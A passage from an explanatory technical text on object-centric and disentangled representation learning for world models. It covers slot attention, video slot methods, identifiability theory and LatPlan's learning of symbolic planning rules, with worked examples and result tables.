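Here k, q and v are learned linear maps into a D-dimensional space. The score M measures how well patch i matches slot j. The second line applies a softmax over the slots, which divides each patch among them in shares that add up to 1. The slots compete because a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Ordinary attention normalizes over the patches instead, so two slots could both attend to the whole ball. The third line gives each slot the mean of the patch features, weighted by its shares. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, then combines this mean with the slot's old value.

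In a small example, a picture has three patches, two showing halves of the ball and one showing the leaf. To simplify the arithmetic, we leave out the learned maps and the division by √D, and set each slot directly to its new mean. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). The scores for a ball patch are 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for slot A and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for slot B, and the softmax turns them into shares of 0.69 and 0.31.

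| Patch | Features | Share of slot A | Share of slot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of the ball | (4, 0) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Right half of the ball | (4, 0) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Leaf | (0, 4) | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.69, so its new value is (2 × 0.69 × 4, 0.31 × 4) / 1.69 = (3.27, 0.73). Slot B moves to (1.89, 2.11). In the next round, slot A's share of each ball patch rises from 69 to 99.6 percent, and so does slot B's share of the leaf.

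The random start is necessary because if both slots began at (0.5, 0.5), each would get half of every patch, compute the same mean and stay identical.

During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size image and a mask. A softmax across the slots makes the masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the sum of the masked images is the reconstruction. The training error is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original picture, and it doesn't refer to objects. Dividing the scene by object is one efficient way to reduce this error, since a small vector can describe one whole ball more easily than half a ball and half a leaf. But the model can learn other divisions. In one of five runs on pictures of Tetris-like pieces, it divided the image into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average.

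### Measuring object discovery

Researchers compare the masks with hand-made or simulated ones, which the model never sees in training. The usual measure is the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI). It takes all pairs of pixels that lie on objects and counts how often the predicted and true groupings agree about whether the two pixels belong together. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and R₀ is the share expected by chance, then

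ARI = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀).

Random grouping scores 0 and perfect grouping scores 1, or 100 when papers report percentages. For video, each group spans all frames, so a slot that jumps from one object to another lowers the score.

FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so a mask that covers a ball of 100 pixels and also 100 pixels of the wall behind it scores the same as a mask that covers only the ball. Mean best overlap (mBO) penalizes the extra pixels. For each true object, it finds the predicted mask with the largest ratio of shared area to combined area. It then averages these ratios over all the objects. The ball's ratio in this example is 100/200, or 50 percent.

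On rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, Locatello and colleagues' slot attention model scored an FG-ARI of 98.8. A baseline that replaced slot attention with an ordinary network, in which each slot has a fixed place in the output, scored 60.4. Slot attention still scored 98.5 on grayscale versions, so it wasn't just sorting pixels by color. A model trained on at most six objects also did well on scenes with up to ten when it received 11 slots instead of seven. This is possible because all slots start from the same distribution and share one format, so any slot can hold any object. But the researchers expected the method to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds because it reconstructs pixels.

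### What motion adds

Two frames of a striped ball may show that its stripes belong together, because the stripes move together, whereas a single frame doesn't show this. If the ball and the leaf on the small screen are each equally likely to go left, go right or stay, they happen to make the same move in about a third of the transitions. One transition can therefore be misleading, but the chance that they match ten times in a row is 1 in 59,049. Shared motion works equally well as a cue for both objects. Unlike a latent action model, a method that only looks for objects doesn't have to identify which of them the player controls.

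*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) built this cue into SAVi, which extends slot attention to video. For each frame, slot attention corrects the slots using the new image. A second network, in which the slots exchange information, then predicts their values for the next frame, and slot attention starts from these predictions instead of random values. A slot that holds the ball is therefore already close to the ball's features when the next frame arrives.

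With pixel reconstruction, SAVi reached an FG-ARI of 92.8 on simple synthetic videos, but on scenes with scanned toys and shoes in front of photographic backgrounds, its slots settled on fixed patches or stripes of the image. Two other methods also failed on these scenes. Kipf and colleagues then had the decoder predict optical flow instead of colors and gave the slots a hint about each object in the first frame, such as a bounding box, which raised the FG-ARI to 77.4. A single point at the center of each object worked as well as a box, and the method tolerated errors in the points of up to about 20 percent of an object's size. Clustering the flow, starting from the same points, scored only 32.6.

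Without flow, the model found no meaningful objects in these scenes, and without hints, its performance fell sharply. The flow came from the simulator, but estimates from a network trained without labels worked almost as well. The hints, however, require someone to mark the objects in the first frame of every training clip. Flow also gives little information about objects that never move, a weakness these datasets barely test because nearly everything in them moved.

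### Learning objects from predicted change alone

C-SWM goes further and has no decoder. An image network produces K maps, one for each slot, and a shared encoder turns each map into a short vector zₖ. A transition network T predicts how each vector will change, taking into account the other vectors and the action. The prediction error is

H = (1/K) Σₖ ‖zₖ + Tₖ(z, a) − z′ₖ‖².

As in joint-embedding prediction, identical vectors for every frame would bring H to zero. To prevent this, C-SWM also draws a random state from the recordings, encodes it as z̃, and computes its distance from the true next state:

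H̃ = (1/K) Σₖ ‖z̃ₖ − z′ₖ‖².

The full loss is

L = H + max(0, γ − H̃), with γ = 1.

If all frames have the same vectors, H and H̃ are both zero and the loss is 1. The loss can approach zero only if the predictions are accurate and the random state is at least a distance of 1 away, by this measure. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) reports that changing how the random states are drawn had a surprisingly large effect on C-SWM's performance.

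In the block world, each slot's map picked out one block, and the two-number vectors reproduced the grid of positions, apart from a rotation or reflection. The model also learned that a block can't move into an occupied cell. Without the part of T that connects the slots, accuracy after ten steps fell from 99.9 to 89.7 percent. An autoencoder-based world model reached 6.5 percent.

C-SWM uses action labels, and in the block world these also identify which block the agent pushes. Each slot has its own action input, which is zero unless the agent pushes that slot's block. On the ball-and-leaf screen, this would mean giving "right" as an input to slot 1 only. Slot 1 could then predict best by representing whatever "right" moves, so the label helps to find the object as well as predict its motion. These results therefore aren't evidence that predicted change is enough to find objects in unlabeled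 video.

The encoder can't distinguish identical objects because it assigns objects to slots by appearance. The model also assumes that the environment is deterministic. The benefit of slots was less clear in Atari games. Five slots gave the best predictions for Space Invaders, but a single slot did better than three or five for Pong.

### From synthetic scenes to real video

Until about 2022, most successes came from rendered scenes. DINOSAUR, by Seitzer and colleagues (2023), has the decoder predict features from DINO, the predecessor of the image network DINOv2, instead of pixels. Patches of a dog may differ in color but have similar DINO features, which makes the whole dog easier to describe with one slot. SAVi++ (2022) moved toward real footage by adding depth as a training signal, which requires more than plain video.

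VideoSAUR (Zadaianchuk et al., 2023) combines DINO features with motion. For each patch in a frame, it predicts how similar each patch in a later frame will be to it, which indicates where the patch's contents have moved. This provides a motion cue without optical flow or hints.

Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, address a problem that remained. When something briefly hides a person, VideoSAUR may put the person in a different slot afterward. A world model would then treat the person's future as that of another object. Their method, SlotContrast, adds a loss that compares the slots of successive frames:

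ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, s′ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(sᵢ, s′ₖ)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is 0.1, and the sum runs over the other slots. Suppose there are only two slots, and that a slot's similarity is 0.9 to the next slot with the same object and 0.1 to the other. If the objects keep their slots, ℓ = −(0.9 − 0.1)/0.1 = −8. If they trade places, it is +8.

A model could satisfy this within one video by starting the slots far apart and leaving them there, so SlotContrast also compares slots across the 64 videos in a training batch. All videos begin with the same learned starting slots, so slot 3 in one video differs from slot 3 in another only if the slots encode what is in the picture.

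The table shows scores over whole videos. MOVi-E contains rendered scenes with up to 23 objects, and YouTube-VIS contains ordinary YouTube clips. None of the models was trained with object labels.

| Method | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS, FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi (no hints) | 42.8 | not tested | not tested |
| STEVE (reconstructs images) | 50.6 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| VideoSAUR | 73.9 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
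| VideoSAUR with DINOv2 | 77.1 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| SlotContrast | 82.9 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

SlotContrast outperforms the other methods here, but its FG-ARI scores on real video are less than half its scores on synthetic video. Its masks on synthetic video are also less sharp than VideoSAUR's.

The new loss explains only part of the lead. On YouTube-VIS, Manasyan and colleagues' model scored 35.3 without it, already 4.1 points above VideoSAUR with DINOv2, and the loss added 2.7. A small network that adapts the DINOv2 features made a larger difference, since the model scored only 33.7 with the loss but without this network. DINOv2 gives two dogs nearly the same features, and the adapted features distinguish them better. The loss helped far more on MOVi-C, a simpler synthetic dataset, where it raised the score from 49.7 to 69.3. For objects that become completely hidden in MOVi-C clips, mask overlap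 rose from 16 to 21 percent, so the model still loses them most of the time.

For still photographs, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, report the highest scores among the methods they compare. On COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes, their mask overlap for individual objects is 36.7 percent, compared with 35.0 for the earlier method SPOT and 31.6 for DINOSAUR. They leave out the FG-ARI metric, arguing that it can make segmentations look better than they are because it ignores the background and exact boundaries.

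### How many slots, and what counts as an object?

Most of these methods need the number of slots to be set in advance. SlotContrast uses 7 for YouTube clips and 15 for MOVi-E. With too few slots, two objects have to share one, and with too many, the model may split an object across several. The number of objects varies from picture to picture, so no single setting is right for all.

QASA chooses the slots separately for each picture. It starts with more than enough and gives each one a quality score:

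Qⱼ = (slot j's shares of the patches where it has the largest share) / (all of slot j's shares).

After the first update in the ball-and-leaf example, slot A has the largest share of both ball patches, so its quality is 1.38/1.69 = 0.82. Slot B has the largest share of only the leaf, so its quality is 0.69/1.31 = 0.53. After another update, both qualities are close to 1. During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality until they account for 80 percent of the picture, skipping any that mostly repeat what the chosen slots already cover. Only the chosen slots contribute much to the reconstruction, which trains the model to concentrate each object in one slot. At test time, all slots compete as usual.

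On COCO, the selection raised the mask overlap from 25.5 to 36.7 percent. The designer still has to set a maximum number of slots and three thresholds, but these settings seem to need less careful tuning. On MOVi-E, the score stayed between 38.3 and 39.5 percent for maximums from 24 to 64. Where the number of objects varies less, a well-chosen fixed number of slots remains competitive. SPOT did slightly better than QASA on both synthetic datasets.

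Even when there are enough slots, they can divide a scene badly. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. VideoSAUR spread objects over several slots and mixed them with the background, while SlotContrast gave the agent, the block and the goal one slot each. In the paper's tests, planning succeeded more often when the slots were cleaner, up to a point.

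Whether some of these apparent errors really are errors depends on what the objects will be used for. A car is one object to a pedestrian and many to a mechanic, and a video of it driving past gives no reason to separate the wheels' bolts from the wheels. SAVi lets a user request the level of detail. In one test scene, the dataset labels a pair of green toy fists as a single object. SAVi tracked the fists with one slot when given one box around both, and with two slots when given two boxes, even though its training labels covered only whole objects. A robot could use this to request the handle of a cup instead of the cup. But the request is itself a label, and Manasyan and colleagues acknowledge that SlotContrast, which works without such hints, gives no direct control over the level of detail.

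The scores have the same limitation, because they measure agreement with one set of annotations. A model that gave each fist its own slot would score lower on this scene, although that division would be better for a robot that has to pick up one fist.

### Do pretrained segmenters make slot discovery unnecessary?

Segment Anything (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, outlines objects in photographs, and its successor SAM 2 also follows them through video. Both models learned to do this from labeled masks rather than by discovering objects from scratch. According to Manasyan and colleagues, SAM 2's training data included 190,900 masks that follow an object through a video. SlotContrast uses no masks in training, though it depends on DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection.

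Manasyan and colleagues tested how much the labels help by having SAM 2 track SlotContrast's masks from the first frame of each YouTube-VIS clip. This raised the FG-ARI from 38.0 to 46.3 and the mask overlap from 33.7 to 43.7 percent. When a simpler slot model supplied the first masks, SAM 2 reached an FG-ARI of 43.5. The researchers compare SlotContrast with this lower figure and conclude that it has roughly halved the gap to the supervised tracker, from 12.3 points for VideoSAUR to 5.5. The gap is 8.3 points when SAM 2 starts from SlotContrast's own masks.

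SAM 2 did badly on objects that appeared later in the clip, with a mask overlap of 7.8 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for those visible at the start. This is mostly because the test gave SAM 2 masks only for the first frame. A system could look for new objects every few frames and pass them to the tracker. The comparison also doesn't measure how well SAM 2 finds objects by itself, because slot models found them for it.

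For photographs and ordinary video, a pretrained segmenter probably provides better masks, if relying on its labeled training data is acceptable. There is more reason to use slot discovery on recordings that look little like that data, because the segmenter's masks may be poor and new labels may be expensive.

Besides a mask, a world model needs a vector that describes each object and helps predict its future. Slot attention produces both at once, whereas a segmenter needs a separate encoder to turn each masked region into a vector. Vakhitov and colleagues name two world models, FOCUS and OC-STORM, that rely on annotated masks in this way. In such systems the segmenter divides the image, but the world model still represents the scene with one vector per object.

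## Can unlabeled data determine the right concepts?

Slots divide a scene into objects, but the vector in a slot may still mix the ball's position with its color. Such underlying quantities are called factors of variation, or factors. A representation is disentangled if each latent follows a single factor, and entangled if the latents mix several. Learning a disentangled representation without labels requires that the frames determine the factors. Otherwise, a learner can fit the data perfectly with the wrong factors.

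### Why independence is not enough

One approach, independent component analysis (ICA), looks for latent factors that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Nonlinear ICA allows the observations to depend on the factors through any smooth, reversible function. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence doesn't determine the factors in the nonlinear case. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, they could construct a function of both that is independent of x₁, as described in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018).

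Height and weight, for example, are related, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and a person's height and percentile together still determine their weight. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. The two variables in each pair are independent, and either pair determines a person's height and weight.

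The problem is easiest to see with normal distributions. Suppose that the ball and the leaf can stop anywhere, and that their positions b and l, measured from the middle of the screen, are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density,

p(b, l) = (1/2π) exp(−(b² + l²)/2),

depends only on how far the point (b, l) is from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

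u₁ = (b − l)/√2 and u₂ = (b + l)/√2.

Apart from scale, u₁ is the gap between the two objects and u₂ is their midpoint. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent if they are jointly normal. A decoder can compute b and l from u₁ and u₂ and draw the same frames. Every other rotation angle works too, so infinitely many representations fit the data equally well, and collecting more frames won't narrow them down.

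*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that non-normal factors solve the problem if the observations are a linear mixture of the factors. For example, when b and l are uniform, the possible points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, where an extreme value of u₁ allows only one value of u₂, so the two are no longer independent. But images aren't linear mixtures, and a nonlinear model can stretch each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into uniform variables. These are independent, although each one is a mixture of b and l.

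Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be reversibly mixed in infinitely many ways that leave their distribution unchanged, even though every new variable depends on every factor. To recover the original factors from unlabeled data, a learner therefore needs further assumptions that are true of the data.

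### An experiment with 12,000 models

Neural networks might still have a built-in tendency to find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six variants of the variational autoencoder, which has the same noise bottleneck that some latent action models use. Each variant adds a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each variant on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

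The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed, which could make a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing settings on a dataset whose factors were known and using them on another dataset. These settings matched or beat a random choice in 59 percent of trials, or 55 percent when the measure of disentanglement changed too. So even if a method trains without labels, someone may need labels to recognize a successful run.

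All six methods learned from separate images. Locatello and colleagues suggested that the order of frames in a video might provide some of the missing information.

### Sparse changes between frames

Suppose the ball moves one unit to the right and the leaf stays still. The change is (1, 0) in the true coordinates (b, l) and about (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated ones. Both vectors have length 1, so a penalty on squared length is the same for both. But their L1 norms are 1 and about 1.41, so an L1 penalty, which favors sparse changes, selects the true coordinates.

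Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, turned this idea into a theorem and a method called SlowVAE. They assume that the factors change independently, and that the probability density of a change Δ in one factor is proportional to

exp(−λ|Δ|^α).

With α = 2 this is a normal distribution, and the rotation problem remains. With a smaller α, most changes are very small and a few are large. For any α below 2, only the true factors, up to their order and signs, reproduce the distribution of frame pairs. The theorem also requires the model to use the correct α and λ.

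To see whether real objects move this way, Klindt and colleagues measured over 300,000 transitions of object outlines in YouTube and driving videos. The changes in position and size were highly sparse, with a best-fitting α of about 0.5. But the factors weren't independent, because motion typically changes an object's position and apparent size together.

Sparsity also depends on how often things move. On the ball-and-leaf screen, each object moves in two thirds of the steps. Away from the edges, the average L1 norm of the change is 1.33 in the true coordinates and 1.26 in the rotated ones, so the same preference would select the wrong coordinates. The rotated average is lower because when both objects move right, b and l both change but the gap doesn't. If each object moved in only one step in ten, the averages would be 0.20 and 0.27, and the preference would select the true coordinates.

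### Changing conditions and shared factors

Independence becomes more informative when conditions change in a known way. Suppose the ball's position has variance 1 and the leaf's has variance 4 in one batch of recordings, and these variances are swapped in a second batch. The covariance of the gap and the midpoint is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the first batch and +1.5 in the second. Only the true coordinates are independent in both. If both variances had instead grown by the same factor, for example from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8, the second batch would not have helped.

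The batch number here is an auxiliary variable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses such variables in a method called iVAE. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, note that time, the previous observation or an action can also be the auxiliary variable. The factors must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and the variable must affect their distributions strongly enough.

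Locatello and several coauthors took another approach in 2020, using pairs of images that share some factors exactly, without labels identifying which ones. If one pair shares the ball's position and color, and another shares its position and size, position is the only factor shared in both pairs. Their proof requires every factor to have some chance of being singled out this way. Successive video frames can serve as pairs only if some factors don't change at all between them.

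### Sparse mechanisms

Lachapelle and colleagues allow every factor to change at every step, but look for simple rules governing those changes. They draw an arrow to a factor from each factor or agent action that affects its next value. In their example, a person steers a robot in a scene with a tree and a ball. The tree's next position depends only on its current one. The robot's depends on its own current position, the action and the tree, which it may bump into. The ball's depends on all three objects. Entangled latents would generally need more arrows, so the method learns the latents and arrows together and penalizes the number of arrows.

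On our screen, the effect of pressing "right" takes one arrow to describe in the true coordinates, where only the ball's position changes, and two if we use the gap and the midpoint, since both change. A learner that knows the actions and favors fewer arrows would therefore choose the true coordinates.

The theorem can apply without actions if each factor depends on its own past, no two factors directly affect each other, and the rules of change are complicated enough. Our screen fails the last condition because, away from the edges, each object's next position is just its old position plus a random step, and the same is true of the gap and the midpoint. Two balls that can push each other fail the condition on mutual effects, so separating them with the theorem would require more information, such as an action that moves only one.

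The experiments used synthetic data in which a random neural network turned ten factors into 20 measurements. With a suitable penalty on arrows, the method disentangled the factors much better than earlier methods did. Most of the earlier methods mixed the factors together but kept the information, since a linear regression could recover the factors from their latents.

### Interventions

Causal representation learning aims to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them, and much of this work relies on interventions. An intervention changes the rule that sets one factor and leaves the other rules unchanged, as when someone places the ball by hand. *CITRIS* (2022) uses sequences in which zeros and ones mark which factors were intervened on at each step. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a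 learner can't tell two factors apart if interventions always target both together, so some interventions must target one without the other.

Even then, the method identifies only the part of a factor that interventions affect. If interventions affect the ball's position but not its color, the guarantee covers only its position.

### When are objects identifiable?

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, make no assumption about independence or motion. They instead assume two things about how a scene turns into pixels:

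- **Compositionality:** each pixel depends on at most one object.
- **Irreducibility:** no object can be divided into two groups of pixels that share no information.

To measure shared information, they count how many separate numbers are needed to describe small changes in a group of pixels. This count is the rank of J, the matrix of the pixels' derivatives with respect to the latents. Two groups S₁ and S₂ share information if

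rank J(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂).

If only positions vary, each half of the ball has rank 1. The whole ball also has rank 1, because both halves depend on the same position. This is less than the sum of the halves' ranks, so the halves belong to the same object. The ball and the leaf together have rank 2, which equals the sum of their ranks, so they are separate objects.

Suppose a model has two slots with one number each. If each slot drew half of the ball and half of the leaf, each would need both positions, so the model would need four numbers, but it has only two. Brady and colleagues prove that a model with no spare latents must give each object its own slot if it reconstructs every frame perfectly and lets each pixel depend on only one slot. But position and color may still be mixed within a slot.

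Existing models don't meet these conditions exactly, but the theory helps predict how they perform. Brady and colleagues tested slot attention and two other methods on images of two to four simple shapes. Models that reconstructed well and made each pixel depend on one slot tended to separate the objects better. These models also had more latents than necessary, and their slots contained some information about other objects. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) added conditions under which a model also handles new combinations of objects, and also tested the theory on synthetic images.

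The table compares the labels these approaches need. Lachapelle's theorem is similar, but it concerns latent actions rather than factors of the state.

| Source of information | Labels needed | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse changes | None | Each factor |
| Auxiliary variable | The variable itself, which can be time or the previous frame | Each factor, or a linear mixture if the conditions are weaker |
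| Pairs with shared factors | None, if suitable pairs are available | Each factor |
| Sparse mechanisms | Sometimes actions | Each factor and the arrows |
| Interventions, as in CITRIS | Which factors someone intervened on at each step | The parts that respond to interventions |
| One object per pixel | None | One slot per object |

### Do the assumptions hold in natural video?

Ordinary video breaks most of these assumptions at least some of the time. When the camera turns, every object's position in the image changes at once, so the change isn't sparse. When one object hides another, different states produce the same frame, but nearly all the theorems assume that a frame determines the factors. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that reflections, translucent objects and the borders between overlapping objects violate compositionality. Internet video also has no record of interventions.

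A method can still be useful when its theorem's assumptions fail, but this is hard to check in natural video because nobody knows the true factors. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) points out, measuring how well a method recovers the factors requires data in which they are known. Most tests therefore use simulations, often ones that satisfy the theory's assumptions. For example, *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports that, on rendered images of this kind, its latents explained at least 96 percent of the variance in the true factors.

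In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test from real equipment, a tunnel with a colored light, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. Five factors vary: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A simple network trained with labels could reliably predict all five from the images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

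The researchers tested one method from each of three families, which use interventions, multiple views of the same factors, and sequences with interventions. None consistently recovered the factors. The first method received 60,000 images from settings that closely followed its assumptions about the factors, but its latents had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true factors, compared with 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator. The researchers conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise from the light and the camera. The second method couldn't separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs included an almost exact reading of one of them.

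Most of the methods also failed on the simulated data, so noise isn't the only problem. These failures are strong evidence against using these methods on natural video in their current form, since the tunnel is much simpler than a street scene. They are weaker evidence about SlowVAE or the theory of objects, which Gamella and colleagues didn't test.

Some recent theory is about recovering groups of factors instead of single ones. For factors arranged in L layers, *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which 2L + 1 adjacent observations determine them as a group. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues prove a similar result in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) for the group of factors that interventions affect. This group must include all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions must vary enough to cover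 it.

They tested two versions of their approach on a simulated robot arm with six joints. In the first, the data met the usual strong assumptions, including separate interventions on each joint. The method did not use joint angles in training. After a simple calibration with 1,000 labeled samples, it had an average squared error of 0.105 across the joints. A supervised model had an error of 0.153 with labels for 1 percent of the data, 0.081 with 5 percent and 0.006 with all of it.

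The second version used continuous videos in which the arm mainly moved a chosen joint but the others moved too. With 32 latents, the ones reserved for the intervened factors explained 61 percent of the variance in those factors, compared with 23 percent when the model was trained only to reconstruct. This improvement doesn't show that the method separated one joint from another. The lighting, camera and background also stayed fixed, and the researchers had to specify how many factors the interventions affected.

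### Are the recovered factors the ones people use?

Even perfect recovery would only mean that the latents match the factors in one particular description of how the data arose. In the light tunnel, that description is the five control settings. How much the two filters dim the light depends mainly on the difference between their angles, so a person looking at the picture would probably mention its color and brightness rather than the angle of each filter. A model with latents for hue and brightness would score poorly on this test, although many people would find that model easier to understand.

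The theory of objects is more closely connected to human perception. Brady and colleagues note that objects have no generally accepted definition, but that theirs resembles two principles from psychology: people tend to group things that move together and things that look alike. A method based on this definition would plausibly often find the objects people see, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

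Recovering separate factors may not help with later tasks either. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer labeled examples to learn a later task. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better ones might still need fewer.

On the ball-and-leaf screen, the right factors depend on the controls. If one lever moved both objects together, another moved them apart, and players seldom used both at once, the midpoint and the gap would usually change separately. A learner that prefers sparse changes would then correctly choose the midpoint and gap over the two positions. But a person asked what is on the screen would still name a ball and a leaf.

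## How can transitions be turned into symbols that a planner can use?

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It needs facts that are either true or false, such as "the ball is in column 4", and rules for how each action changes them, so it can't use the continuous latents that most of the methods described so far produce. With correct rules, it can solve new tasks without training, and some planners guarantee the shortest solution. People usually write the facts and rules by hand, but several methods try to learn them from transitions.

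### Facts, preconditions and effects

The standard format, called STRIPS, describes an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give this example:

| OpenDoor | |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed |
| Makes true | nothing |
| Makes false | DoorClosed |

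If s is the set of facts that are true now, the action a leads to

s′ = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

where DEL(a) lists the facts that a makes false and ADD(a) those it makes true. Every other fact keeps its value, so the door stays unlocked.

On the ball-and-leaf screen, moving right takes nine such actions, one for each column the ball can leave. The action for column 4 requires Ball4, makes it false and makes Ball5 true. A relational rule replaces all nine by using predicates, which are facts with blanks to fill in. Right(x, y) requires BallAt(x) and NextColumn(x, y), makes BallAt(x) false and makes BallAt(y) true. The same rule works on a wider screen. Planners can read both kinds of rule from a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). But classical planning assumes that each action has only one possible result in a given state, so these rules can't describe the leaf's random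 drift.

### LatPlan on the sliding-tile puzzle

LatPlan learns facts and actions from pairs of images without being given names for either. Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced it in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, and Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) published a much expanded version under the same title.

One of their tests is the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and an empty cell. Each image shows the grid as handwritten digits, with a 0 for the empty cell, and each move swaps the 0 with a neighboring digit. The researchers sampled 5,000 image pairs, about half a percent of the 967,680 possible transitions. The pairs don't indicate which tile moved, or even that there are tiles.

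First, an autoencoder turns each image into a vector of bits. During training, the vector's values start out continuous and gradually approach 0 or 1, so that each can serve as a true-or-false fact. The puzzle has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and 19 bits would be enough to give each one its own code. Such a compact code is hard to learn, so the vector can have up to 300 bits.

The simplest way to get actions is to turn each recorded transition into a separate action. If the bits change from 0011 to 0101, the action requires the first two bits to be false and the last two to be true, and it makes the second bit true and the third false. A planner with these actions could only repeat transitions in the data. LatPlan therefore adds a latent action model that works on the bits and gives each transition one of up to 6,000 action labels.

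An unrestricted forward model could give a label different effects in every state. When Asai and colleagues translated an early version into rules, the resulting file was too large for planners. The later versions compute each bit separately:

z′ⱼ = 1 if m(zⱼ) + eⱼ(a) > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where m is an increasing function and eⱼ(a) depends only on the action. Suppose m turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1. If eⱼ(a) is 3, the new bit is always 1, so the action makes this fact true. If eⱼ(a) is −3, the new bit is always 0, and if eⱼ(a) is 0, the bit keeps its value. There are no other possibilities, so every learned action fits the STRIPS format. The autoencoder and the latent action model train together, which pushes the bits toward a form in which such simple actions are enough.

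This rules out an action that sets a bit in some states and clears it in others. As a result, LatPlan needs many actions. It learned 1,263 for the 8-puzzle, where a player has at most four moves at a time. Hand-written STRIPS rules with one fact for each pairing of tile and cell would need 192, because the empty cell can move in 24 ways across the board, and each move can involve any of the eight tiles.

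To find preconditions, the final version of LatPlan also trains a model to predict the old bits from the new bits and the action. The bits that this model always sets to the same value become the action's preconditions. LatPlan then writes everything to a PDDL file.

A user supplies images of the starting arrangement and the goal. The encoder turns both into bits, an existing planner, Fast Downward, finds a sequence of actions, and the decoder draws the state after each action. As *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) notes, an agent can't directly interpret or execute the plan itself, but a person or robot can follow the images.

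The table shows results for 40 problems of each type, using the planner setting that solved the most.

| Puzzle | Plans found | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| 15-puzzle made from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut (each press flips several lights) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with distorted images | 40 | 40 | 40 |
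| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Sokoban (pushing crates) | 40 | 39 | 38 |

These are best-case figures, because for each puzzle Asai and colleagues tried 30 combinations of network settings and reported results from the one that solved the most of these same problems. The last column also depends on how the settings were chosen. When they instead chose the settings that found the most plans of minimum length, every correct plan for the 8-puzzle's usual goal had minimum length.

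LatPlan did badly on a version of the Towers of Hanoi with only 256 states, possibly because some features, such as the smallest disk appearing near the top of the image, were rare in the data. It also needs retraining whenever someone adds a block to Blocksworld. Its training pairs came from a broad random sample of each puzzle's states, which would be hard to collect outside a simulator. A video of someone playing would cover far fewer states.

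### Why the bits are unstable

With up to 300 bits for a puzzle that needs 19, many bits carry no information. The autoencoder's training penalty for each bit is

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)),

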